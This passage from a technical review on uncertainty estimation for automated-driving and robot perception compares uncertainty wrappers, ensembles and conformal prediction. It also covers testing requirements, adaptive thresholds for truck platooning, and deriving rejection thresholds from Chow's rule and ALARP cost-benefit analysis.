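Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth the jumps. The best, a random forest that averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree. The Brier score measures the average squared error of the estimates. But the forest's overconfidence was 0.059, compared with 0.0000007 for the single tree. For a safety function, the small gain in Brier score does not justify the added overconfidence, so a good overall score is not enough to choose an uncertainty estimator.

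The wrapper's guarantee is more specific than an overall error rate, but it still applies only to the average over a group. The group "rain at night" includes pedestrians in reflective jackets and pedestrians in black coats, and the wrapper assigns both the same u unless clothing is a quality factor. Adding factors makes the groups more specific but leaves fewer test examples in each.

More groups also mean more chances for a bound to be wrong. A tree with eight levels of yes-or-no questions can have 256 groups. If each bound holds at 95% confidence, the expected number of bounds that are too low is up to about 13. At 99.9%, the confidence level in the traffic-sign study, it is about 0.26.

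Other researchers have built on similar ideas without a tree. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines a detector's own uncertainty with environmental conditions in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, and applies it to automated valet parking. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calculates confidence intervals for perception error rates from a limited set of labelled data and uses them to block unsafe actions. Its safety guarantee holds if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, so it also depends on how well the data represent the conditions in service.

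### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points. If all of them agree, the output is more likely to be right. If five models estimate the probability of a pedestrian as 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.79, and the wide spread indicates that the output is less certain.

An ensemble requires no list of quality factors and responds to the individual image, so its uncertainty estimate is more specific to the present situation than a wrapper's. But as Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, it gives no probabilistic guarantee. The members usually learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake with the same confidence. If none of them has seen an overturned truck, their agreement that the road is clear is weak evidence that no such truck is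 there.

Whether ensembles improve calibration depends on the task. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on data from other places, scanners or populations. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and changed data. But Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Query2Uncertainty* that ensembles of six 3D object detectors were no better calibrated than a single uncorrected detector. They attribute this to the step that merges the members' boxes, which can combine objects that are close together. Image classification has no such step, so its better results may not carry over to detecting pedestrians on a crowded street.

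### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, rather than a single answer with a probability, and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a blurred speed-limit sign, the set might be "50 or 60".

The method needs a score for how badly an answer fits an input. *PUNCC*, a paper on a software library for these methods, describes how engineers calculate this score for the correct answer to each calibration example and choose a cut-off near the top of the range. With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

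The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random photograph from the same collection meets this condition, but one from a foggy morning doesn't if most of the calibration photographs are sunny. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. The sets could contain the right answer 92% of the time by day and 82% at night and still meet a 90% target if four-fifths of the cases are by day.

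Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show how much this matters. They used a related method, conformal risk control, to choose the score above which a detector reports an object. The aim was to miss no more than 20% of objects on average. (This is a limit on the miss rate, so it is not a bound on u.)

With one cut-off for all kinds of bad weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. It exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. With a cut-off calibrated on clear days, it missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but at night this produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to drive with.

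Calibrating separately for each condition also requires the system to identify the current condition, and the researchers' attempts to recognise the weather from camera images did not distinguish fog from other conditions. Wrappers have the same weakness, because a faulty measurement of rain or haze puts the input in the wrong group and so gives it the wrong bound.

In the comparison that introduced the combined approach, Jöckel and colleagues found that wrappers gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single outputs, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. Combining the two methods worked best for producing prediction sets. One of the researchers invented the wrapper, but the findings fit what each method is designed to do. Checking an output against an acceptable uncertainty threshold requires an uncertainty estimate for that output, which the wrapper provides directly.

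### When conditions change

All these methods learn from past data, and the most useful tests are therefore those in which the conditions differ from that data. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of the detectors show the pattern:

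| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | Pedestrians missed, clear day | Pedestrians missed, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1 points | 1.4 points | 45% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 points | 25.6 points | 41% | 61% |
| DETR | 43.8 points | 57.9 points | 45% | 69% |

The miss rates cover every labelled person in the images, whether or not they were in the vehicle's way. The day and night images also come from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole change.

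Of the three detectors, YOLO11m shows most clearly that even a low calibration error doesn't bound the number of missed pedestrians. Its calibration improved slightly at night while it missed many more pedestrians. Calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports, so an engineer who monitored it alone would conclude that the detector was coping well with the dark.

For the other two detectors, calibration was poor to begin with and became worse. Correcting the scores beforehand helps, but much of the benefit disappears when conditions change. Beemelmanns and colleagues recalibrated one detector that uses cameras and another that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They then tested both on normal data and on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption, such as snow. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

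| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard correction | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Correction that allows for unfamiliar inputs | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The standard correction is isotonic regression, which maps scores to observed accuracy separately for each type of object. On corrupted data it was still much better than no correction, but its error more than doubled for cameras and nearly quadrupled for lidar. The study's method reduces confidence when an object looks unlike those in the training data. It helped more when the camera detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, cutting the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

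Temperature scaling can fail to improve calibration when conditions differ from those it was fitted to. In a test on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that scaling fitted only to clear images left the calibration error under heavy cloud essentially unchanged, at 40.3 points compared with 40.0 before. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under familiar ones.

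A wrapper has an advantage if the change is one of its quality factors and the test data include enough examples of it. If nobody thought to measure the change, the wrapper has no such advantage, and it assigns the output to an ordinary group with an ordinary bound unless the scope check catches it.

Even the lowest calibration error in the study by Mahin and colleagues, 1.25 percentage points, is 1,250 times as large as an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000. Calibration error is an average over all scores, so a detector might be far better calibrated on its most confident outputs, but a result measured in percentage points can't show that it is.

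### How much testing a small bound needs

The only direct evidence for a very small u is a very large number of tests. Suppose a model's true rate of dangerous errors is u. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without one is (1 − u)ⁿ. To support the bound at a confidence of 1 − α, this chance must be no more than α. For small u, that requires about

n = ln(1/α) / u

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the number of tests is about 3/u. At 99.9% confidence, the number of tests rises to about 6.9/u.

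| Bound on u | Tests without an error, 95% confidence | Tests without an error, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 690,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 6,900,000 |

A wrapper needs this many tests in every group of conditions. With 20 groups, a bound of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes 6 million tests in total.

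These figures optimistically assume that the model makes no dangerous errors during the tests. A single error raises the number of tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 to about 474,000. If the true rate is half that bound, the engineers should expect to need about 1.2 million tests and to see around six errors.

Conformal methods have the same problem. In the formula that Taylor and colleagues use, the smallest error limit that n calibration images can support is 1/(n + 1), even if the detector misses nothing. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 images. This is fewer than 300,000 because the guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets, not with 95% confidence for the particular set used.

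Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A camera model that produces ten outputs a second reaches 300,000 in just over eight hours, but successive frames show almost the same scene. Groß and colleagues found strong dependence between errors within a series of traffic-sign images, because conditions such as haze persist from one image to the next. The blood-cell study's 2.29 million calibration examples came from only 33 blood samples.

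If each minute of driving counts as one independent test (a guess for illustration), 300,000 tests take 5,000 hours. A fleet of 50 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day could collect them in ten days. For 1 in a million, the same fleet would need 100 days. That is feasible in dry daylight. But if fog makes up 1% of driving time, collecting 5,000 hours of it takes 500,000 hours of driving, or nearly three years for this fleet. Engineers could send vehicles to foggy places or simulate the fog, but they would have to show that the results apply to the fog on their own roads.

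Each test also needs accurate labels of what was in front of the vehicle. If the labels omit 1 pedestrian in 1,000, some of the model's misses may be scored as correct outputs. The count must also restart when the model changes, since Taylor and colleagues note that retraining a detector invalidates its calibration.

Engineers need fewer tests if they know how often someone is in the path. Suppose reliable counts show that this happens in at most 1 frame in 10,000 on a certain kind of road. Then u stays at about 1 in 100,000 or below as long as the model misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 10. About 30 independent encounters without a miss would support that miss rate at 95% confidence. But the bound depends on the counts being right for this road at this hour. A model that might miss 1 pedestrian in 10 could also pass because the road is usually empty.

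For very small thresholds, the amount of testing can matter more than the quality of the model. The lowest u a wrapper can give in a group with n tests is about ln(1/α)/n. If the threshold is lower than this, the system rejects every output in that group, even if the model is perfect. The traffic-sign study allowed groups with as few as 200 examples, and at 99.9% confidence such a group can't have a bound below 3.4%. The pedestrian study had 402,040 calibration examples and used 99.99% confidence. Even with all the examples in one group and no errors, the bound would have been about 1 in 44,000.

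In practice the bounds are much higher. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study was 0.72%, which applied to 65.9% of cases and required the system to combine several images of each sign. Any misreading of a sign counted as a failure. Many misreadings would be harmless, so a bound on the dangerous ones could be lower. But 0.72% is 720 times the threshold of 10⁻⁵ that Groß and colleagues assumed for a supervised vehicle in their 2022 simulation. At that threshold, a vehicle that relied on this wrapper would reject every output.

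## How have engineers let the threshold vary with the situation?

A threshold strict enough for the most dangerous road can leave a vehicle with no output it is allowed to act on. One remedy is to keep the strict threshold where an error could kill someone and relax it elsewhere. Groß and colleagues applied this to platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under automatic control. They simulated designs with and without a relaxed threshold, so their results show how much the relaxation itself helps.

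### A gap that depends on the leader's grip

The following truck must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. Groß and colleagues take the minimum gap, d, from an existing formal model of safe driving:

d = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time, during which it might still be accelerating at rate a. The follower is guaranteed to brake at a rate of at least b_F, and the leader can brake at a rate of at most b_L. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

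The brakes or the road can limit b_L. Tyres cannot slow a vehicle faster than the friction coefficient μ times gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.14 on ice. A traditional controller has no information about the friction under the leader, so it uses the highest plausible value, 1.1 in the study. This is the cautious choice because more grip lets the leader stop in a shorter distance, which leaves less room for the follower.

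Suppose both trucks travel at 70 km/h, the follower reacts in 0.1 seconds, and it can brake at 6.4 m/s² (an assumed figure that roughly reproduces the study's averages). The formula then gives these gaps:

| Friction assumed for the leader | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (worst case) | 14.6 m |
| 0.9 | 10.7 m |
| 0.8 | 8.0 m |
| 0.7 | 4.6 m |

If the true friction is 0.8 and a learned model estimates 0.7, the follower leaves 4.6 metres but needs 8.0. An estimate of 0.9 only wastes 2.7 metres of road. So u covers only underestimates, because they are the dangerous errors.

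### Four designs

Groß and colleagues place a small component, the uncertainty handler, between the friction model and the part of the controller that calculates the gap. Its design depends on what the model passes on and on whether the threshold can change:

| The model passes on | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One value and its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
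| An uncertainty for every possible value | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

An uncertainty supervisor accepts the reported value if u is within the threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the worst-case value. A safety margin selector searches the whole distribution for a friction value whose uncertainty is just within the threshold.

Suppose the model's best estimate is 0.80 and the threshold is 1 in a million. The supervisor receives 0.95, because engineers have added a fixed margin of 0.15 to make the value less likely to be too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two designs behave as follows:

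| σ | Chance that 0.95 is too low | Supervisor uses | Margin selector uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.95 (gap 11.8 m) | 0.94 (gap 11.7 m) |
| 0.04 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.10 (gap 14.6 m) | 0.99 (gap 12.6 m) |

When the estimate becomes slightly less certain, the supervisor discards it and assumes the worst case, while the margin selector keeps using it and adds a metre to the gap.

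The adaptive versions take an extra input that describes the situation and use it to set the threshold. Groß and colleagues give speed as an example, and suggest separate safety goals for different situations, each with its own integrity level (the grade of dependability required of a safety function) and threshold. They also cite a warning in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, against dividing situations so finely that the integrity level becomes inappropriately low. This could happen because each narrowly defined situation would be rare and so might look unimportant.

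A real controller may depend on several uncertain estimates, so the acceptable uncertainty has to be divided among them. If a total of 1 in a million is divided equally among four estimates, each is allowed 1 in 4 million, and the handler rejects more of them. A fixed division can also leave part of the total unused, when one estimate is below its share while another just exceeds its own. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying a single threshold to the resulting gap, though this makes the gap more complicated to calculate.

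### What each change gained

The simulated trucks drove at 60 to 80 km/h in weather ranging from dry to freezing rain. The friction estimates came from a normal distribution that was narrow on dry roads and wider on slippery ones. For the adaptive designs, the assumed threshold was 1 in 100,000 when a human supervised the truck, which was half the time, and 1 in a million otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average required gaps were:

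| Design | Average gap | Saving over worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.67 m | |
| One uncertainty estimate, fixed at design time | 13.73 m | 6% |
| Supervisor, fixed threshold | 12.65 m | 14% |
| Supervisor, adaptive threshold | 12.31 m | 16% |
| Margin selector, fixed threshold | 10.64 m | 27% |
| Margin selector, adaptive threshold | 10.36 m | 29% |

Adapting the threshold accounts for only a small part of the 29% saving. It shortens the gap by 34 cm with a supervisor and 27 cm with a margin selector, less than 3% in both cases. Passing on a full distribution instead of a single value shortens it by about 2 metres, or 16%. An engineer who could make only one of these changes would gain more by replacing the supervisor with a margin selector than by adapting the threshold.

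Adapting the threshold gains little, partly because errors are assumed to follow a normal distribution. The handler has to add 4.75 standard deviations to the estimate for a threshold of 1 in a million, and 4.26 for 1 in 100,000. In the example with an estimate of 0.80 and a σ of 0.03, accepting ten times as much uncertainty shortens the gap from 11.7 to 11.3 metres. Even a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would shorten it only to 10.5 metres. If very large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies, relaxing the threshold could shorten the gap more, but engineers would need a great deal of data on rare errors to know that.

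With a slower reaction time of 0.8 seconds, every gap in the table is 18.68 metres longer. The best design still saves 4.31 metres because reaction time doesn't affect the leader's braking distance, but that saving is now only 13% of the worst-case gap of 33.35 metres. Adapting the threshold contributes about 1%. Groß and colleagues suggest that road capacity could rise by about 13% under optimal conditions. The increase would be closer to 10% for trucks 16 metres long, because the trucks themselves also take up road space.

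An adaptive threshold is most useful when the friction model is moderately accurate. The gap is short at any threshold if the model is very accurate, and even the looser threshold may not help if the model is poor. For example, none of the designs improved on the worst case with a friction of 0.9 and a σ of 0.1. Some of the value of adaptation would therefore disappear as models improve.

The simulation probably overstates how well all the designs that use uncertainty estimates at runtime perform. Groß and colleagues simulated the friction estimates and calculated u from the same distribution that generated the errors, so u was exactly right. A real uncertainty wrapper would give only a cautious upper bound on u.

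The simulation also doesn't test the argument about severity, because the threshold stayed the same across the narrow range of speeds. The threshold did change with human supervision, but whether supervision justifies a looser threshold is a separate question. The savings of under 3% therefore don't show what a system would gain by accepting more uncertainty at walking pace than on a motorway.

In these designs, the trucks drive closer together when they have better information about uncertainty. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated traffic, where a learned driving agent with unreliable perception tended to keep less distance from the vehicle ahead when it received information about how uncertain its perception was.

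### Estimating the risk instead

An adaptive threshold needs someone to decide beforehand which situations are less dangerous. Alternatively, the vehicle can estimate the risk as it drives. Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed a framework for this called SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment). It uses Bayesian networks to combine uncertain knowledge about the surroundings into an estimate of the current risk. They aimed to improve performance in situations that are better than the worst case.

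Many risk monitors predict what other road users will do from their current position and speed. SINADRA also uses factors that make a behaviour more likely (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021). For example, a child standing beside a stopped school bus is more likely to run into the road than an adult standing at a bus stop, although neither is moving.

Groß and colleagues describe SINADRA as a possible alternative to their own designs and suggest adding perception uncertainty to its network. In an example with invented figures, a camera reports "path clear", with a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone is already there. The chance that someone will step out is 1 in a million on a fenced road and 1 in 1,000 beside a stopped school bus.

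| Place | Someone is already there | Someone steps out | Total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced road | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Stopped school bus | 1 | 100 | 101 |

On the fenced road, perception error accounts for most of the danger, so a better camera model would help. Beside the bus, it accounts for only about 1%, and the vehicle should slow down regardless of the camera model's uncertainty. A threshold on u can't produce this response because it only determines whether the vehicle relies on the camera model's output.

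SINADRA is part of a wider programme at Fraunhofer IESE. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* describes a system that continuously assesses the risk around it and its own capabilities, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. High perception uncertainty could lower the assessed capability, raise the assessed risk, or both, and the system might respond by increasing the distance between vehicles. It could also continue operating with a fault in situations where the fault would do little harm. The paper presents this as a vision, with some parts already built. It leaves open whether engineers can make AI-based risk models as dependable as conventional software, and therefore keeps a simple conventional safety layer as the last defence.

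Dynamic risk management depends heavily on good values of u. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) classifies such schemes by how useful they are and how easily engineers can assure them. It identifies precise, trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in usefulness.

Some evidence suggests that a running system can estimate the likelihood of a collision. In a driving simulator, *ReSonAte* (2021) found a strong correlation between its estimates and the collisions that occurred, although a correlation can be strong even if every estimate is ten times too low. It left to future work both uncertainty about the vehicle's state and the severity of a collision, which an adaptive threshold needs to account for.

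The situation can also affect the estimate of u while the threshold stays the same, as in the parking system of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance. They also used simulations to learn the vehicle's operating limits. One learned rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light if the rain is not too heavy. A person would have to resolve this contradiction before anyone relied on the rules.

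### Choosing the least costly mistake

A system can weigh its possible mistakes by how serious they would be. Liu, Kamale and colleagues did this for traffic signs in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023). Their classifier uses a table that rates how serious it is to mistake each sign for every other. It then chooses the label with the lowest risk, whereas most classifiers choose the most likely label.

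Suppose there is a 92% chance that a blurred sign is a speed limit and an 8% chance that it is a stop sign. With invented costs in thousands of euros, the options are:

| Treat it as | Cost if speed limit | Cost if stop sign | Expected cost | Average cost in worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit: drive on | 0 | 50 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Roadworks: go slowly | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 16.2 |
| Stop sign: stop | 5 | 0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

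A vehicle that acts on the most likely label drives on, one that minimises expected cost drives slowly, and one that minimises the average cost in the worst 10% of cases stops. Liu and colleagues used the last measure, conditional value at risk, which gives more weight to rare, severe outcomes than expected cost does.

Their vehicle also waits for a clearer view if even the best option has a risk above €10,000. This rule works like an adaptive uncertainty threshold. If only one mistake is possible and it costs €100,000, the vehicle can accept up to a 1% chance of making it, because 1% × €100,000 ÷ 10% = €10,000. If the mistake costs €1m, the limit falls to 0.1%. Someone still has to fill in the table of costs, but the situations don't have to be sorted into safe and dangerous ones in advance.

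Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten types of German traffic sign, using images they had blurred and covered with noise. The method increased the share of correct driving actions by nearly 20% compared with choosing the most likely label. With very poor images, it often chose the construction sign, which calls for driving slowly and carefully.

The probabilities in this method come from how much the classifier's answers vary across several noisy images, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer every time would appear low-risk. The results support including costs in the decision, but the method would still need a reliable u.

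Sometimes an uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The simulated vehicle in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) consults a larger AI model in the cloud only when the answer could change its manoeuvre. In one test, while following an unfamiliar vehicle, it made a second query because the answer could determine whether to keep following or overtake. The same idea could reduce needless rejections, since there is no reason to stop over a doubtful label if every plausible label leads to the same action.

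### Tests on real vehicles and robots

One of the clearest examples of tolerating uncertainty where it does little harm is the off-road vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026). The vehicle slid across an open muddy field at high throttle, although its controller's predictions of its motion were very uncertain. It slowed down to pass between a tree and a vehicle-sized ditch. The controller penalises predicted collisions, not uncertainty itself, so uncertainty matters only when there is something to hit. However, this uncertainty was about the vehicle's own motion, and the vehicle might be less safe with equal uncertainty about whether the field was empty.

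Confidence is a poor substitute for information about the situation. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-equipped four-legged robot and a small robot car that relied on its view. Over 65 seconds, the camera system detected people with an average confidence of 0.87 at an average distance of 0.91 metres, and cabinets at about the same distance with an average confidence of only 0.61. A safety margin based on confidence alone would therefore have been smallest around people.

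Confidence explained 9% of the variation in the robots' risk score, and distance explained 37%. The system calculated the score itself, so these figures don't show how well confidence or distance predicts collisions. Dwedar and colleagues used a margin that also allows for errors in locating an obstacle, because a robot can classify an obstacle as a person with high confidence and still get the position wrong.

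*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless racing car that slows down when its uncertainty about the track ahead is high. The team trained a classifier to distinguish seven track layouts, from a straight to a sharp turn. They measured its uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the classifier spreads probability more evenly over the seven layouts.

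| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

The highest possible entropy for seven layouts is 2.81 bits. An even choice among four or five layouts would give an entropy of about 2.2 bits, so the car keeps its full speed until the classifier is very unsure. The classifier was right 75.5% of the time on ordinary images, compared with 67.9% for a conventional network. The requested speed fell more often on a track with fallen and randomly placed cones. Manchingal and colleagues did not report whether the car left the track less often. The response is gradual, but the limits are the same at every speed and everywhere on the track.

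More caution doesn't always make driving safer. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) reports tests of a small car at about 1.5 metres per second, with different allowances for errors in the camera's estimate of the road. The car's largest deviation from the centre line fell from 22.6 cm with a 5 cm allowance to 19.0 cm with a 10 cm allowance, then rose to 22.4 cm with a 20 cm allowance. The 10 cm allowance reduced the average speed by less than 2%.

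Some tests on real machines simulate part of the danger. In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026), a small wheeled robot avoided simulated moving obstacles by changing its route when the estimated risk was high. With a simpler controller, it collided with them. The uncertainty about the obstacles' movements was also simulated.

Work on trains is at an earlier stage. EU rules allow a simpler approval process for a driverless train's vision system if its functions are similar to those of the human driver it replaces, but there are few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements, taken at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and colour contrasts. These could help show how the required performance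 should vary with the situation, but the paper doesn't test an adaptive threshold.

Factory robots commonly slow down when someone enters an outer zone and stop when they enter an inner one. Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* describes, without giving measurements, a robot that also adjusts its speed to the part of the body at risk, which is a way to allow for how severe an injury could be. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replayed recorded sensor data from a motor production line to compare more flexible safety zones with a fixed margin of 0.2 metres. The results suggested that flexible zones would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but the work did not include full safety certification.

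In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the zones in two working factories. They filmed each robot's surroundings for several shifts to see where people walked. A large inner zone lets the robot move quickly, but passers-by often trigger it. Shrinking the zone reduces the number of stops, but the robot may then have to move more slowly so that it can stop in time. The researchers looked for the zone size that lost the least production time while still meeting the safety standard's separation formula.

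In one of the two factories, the required distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both. Bajrami and colleagues compare this with an earlier study that changed the zones continuously and cut task time by up to 26.5%, but assumed idealised perception.

The zones in the two factories did not change during operation. The camera system only recommended a new size, which a safety engineer had to review before anyone used it, so a camera error could make the recommendation worse without making the robot less safe. The companies would not have allowed the cameras into a working factory otherwise. Bajrami and colleagues expect that changing the zones during operation would be much harder, because the perception system itself would then have to meet the standards for safety equipment.

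## What threshold would an ALARP test give?

Groß and colleagues assumed the thresholds in their truck simulation. An ALARP test could derive them instead, because choosing between a doubtful output and a fallback means weighing the risk of using the output against the cost of the fallback. Decision theorists solved the basic version of this problem more than fifty years ago, and ALARP adds a weighting in favour of safety.

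### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, and *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates it. The system rejects an input when the probability of error is above a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. Suppose a machine sorts letters, a misread postcode costs £2, and passing a letter to a clerk costs £0.10. If the probability of error is p, answering has an expected cost of p × £2, so the machine should pass a letter to the clerk whenever p is above 5%.

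Some errors do more harm than others, so the general form of the rule compares expected losses. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe a classifier that finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects the input if even that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting. They note that the loss from rejecting can be hard to state when errors and rejections have different units, as injuries and minutes of delay do. ALARP practice already deals with this by using cost-benefit analysis to express both in money.

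The rule needs a probability of error, not another measure of doubt. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that when all errors are equally bad, the best quantity to compare with the threshold is the probability that the chosen answer is wrong, not the entropy. A classifier that gives one track layout a 60% chance has a 40% chance of error whether the remainder falls on one other layout or is spread over six, but its entropy is much higher in the second case. Going by entropy, the driverless racing car would slow down more in the second case, although it is equally likely to be wrong in both.

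Chow's rule also solves the problem of the thick-walled pipe, where the average value made it hard to see that the last step was very poor. The threshold gives the exchange rate between fallbacks and errors caught for the last step alone. If an engineer lowers a threshold of 1 in 10,000 very slightly, each newly rejected output has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Catching one more error therefore takes about 10,000 more fallbacks, however many errors the earlier reductions caught.

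### Adding gross disproportion

An ALARP test can treat the fallback as a safety measure and determine whether the duty holder is required to use it for this output. Let p be the probability that the output is dangerously wrong, and H the expected harm, in money, if the system acts on such an error. Let C be the cost of the fallback and R the expected harm that the fallback causes.

Acting on the output has an expected harm of pH, while falling back has an expected harm of R. The safety benefit of the fallback is the difference, pH − R. Under the test for any other measure, the duty holder must use the fallback unless

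C > D(pH − R)

where D is the disproportion factor. Dividing by D, adding R and dividing by H gives the threshold:

p* = (R + C/D) / H

The system may act on outputs with p below p* and must use its fallback for the rest. If D is 1, this is Chow's rule with a total rejection cost of R + C. A larger D lowers the threshold. This reflects HSE's position that ALARP does not simply balance costs against benefits.

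D reduces the weight of C but not of R, because R is harm to people. If D multiplied the harm that a fallback prevents but not the harm it causes, a vehicle might have to brake even when braking was more likely to injure someone than driving on. So no disproportion factor, however large, can lower the threshold below R/H, because below that point the fallback does more harm than the error it guards against.

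### Two streets

The figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Walking pace | Busy street | Busy street, fallback carries risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the system acts on an error, H | £200 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost of the fallback, C | £0.10 | £0.10 | £0.10 |
| Harm from the fallback, R | £0 | £0 | £0.05 |
| Disproportion factor, D | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold under Chow's rule | 5 in 10,000 | 10 in 10 million | 15 in 10 million |
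| Threshold under ALARP, p* | 2.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 6 in 10 million |

For the busy street with a harmless fallback, the threshold is (0 + £0.10/10) / £100,000 = 0.0000001. At that threshold, catching one more error takes 10 million fallbacks, which cost £1m and prevent £100,000 of harm. The cost is ten times the benefit, which is the limit that D sets.

The threshold at walking pace is 2,500 times the threshold on the busy street. A factor of 500 comes from the difference in harm and a factor of 5 from the difference in D. (Whether D may change from one street to the next is a separate legal question. With D at 10 in both places, the walking-pace threshold would be 1 in 20,000.)

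These thresholds lie on either side of the two that Groß and colleagues assumed, which differ by only a factor of ten. If the illustrative figures are even roughly right, a threshold set according to the danger would vary far more than theirs did.

It would also change how much testing a developer needs. At 95% confidence, showing that u is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million independent tests without an error. If each minute of driving counts as one test, the fleet of 50 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need 1,000 days, or about 167 days with R at 5p. At walking pace, 12,000 tests are enough, and the fleet could finish them in four hours.

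Even so, some existing estimators cannot meet the walking-pace threshold. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study, 0.72%, is about 29 times that threshold, so a vehicle with such bounds would reject everything on both streets.

### How much is a missed pedestrian worth?

H is the average harm over all the ways an error could turn out, including those in which nothing happens. The money values for injuries are the easy part. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives these averages for Great Britain, which are in fact at 2023 prices:

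| Casualty | Cost |
|---|---|
| Killed | £2,411,659 |
| Seriously injured | £271,003 |
| Slightly injured | £20,892 |
| Average of all casualties | £99,048 |

Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs* explains that the values combine medical costs, lost output and what people would pay to avoid the pain, grief and suffering. The value for a death is close to the £2.5m the pipeline operators use.

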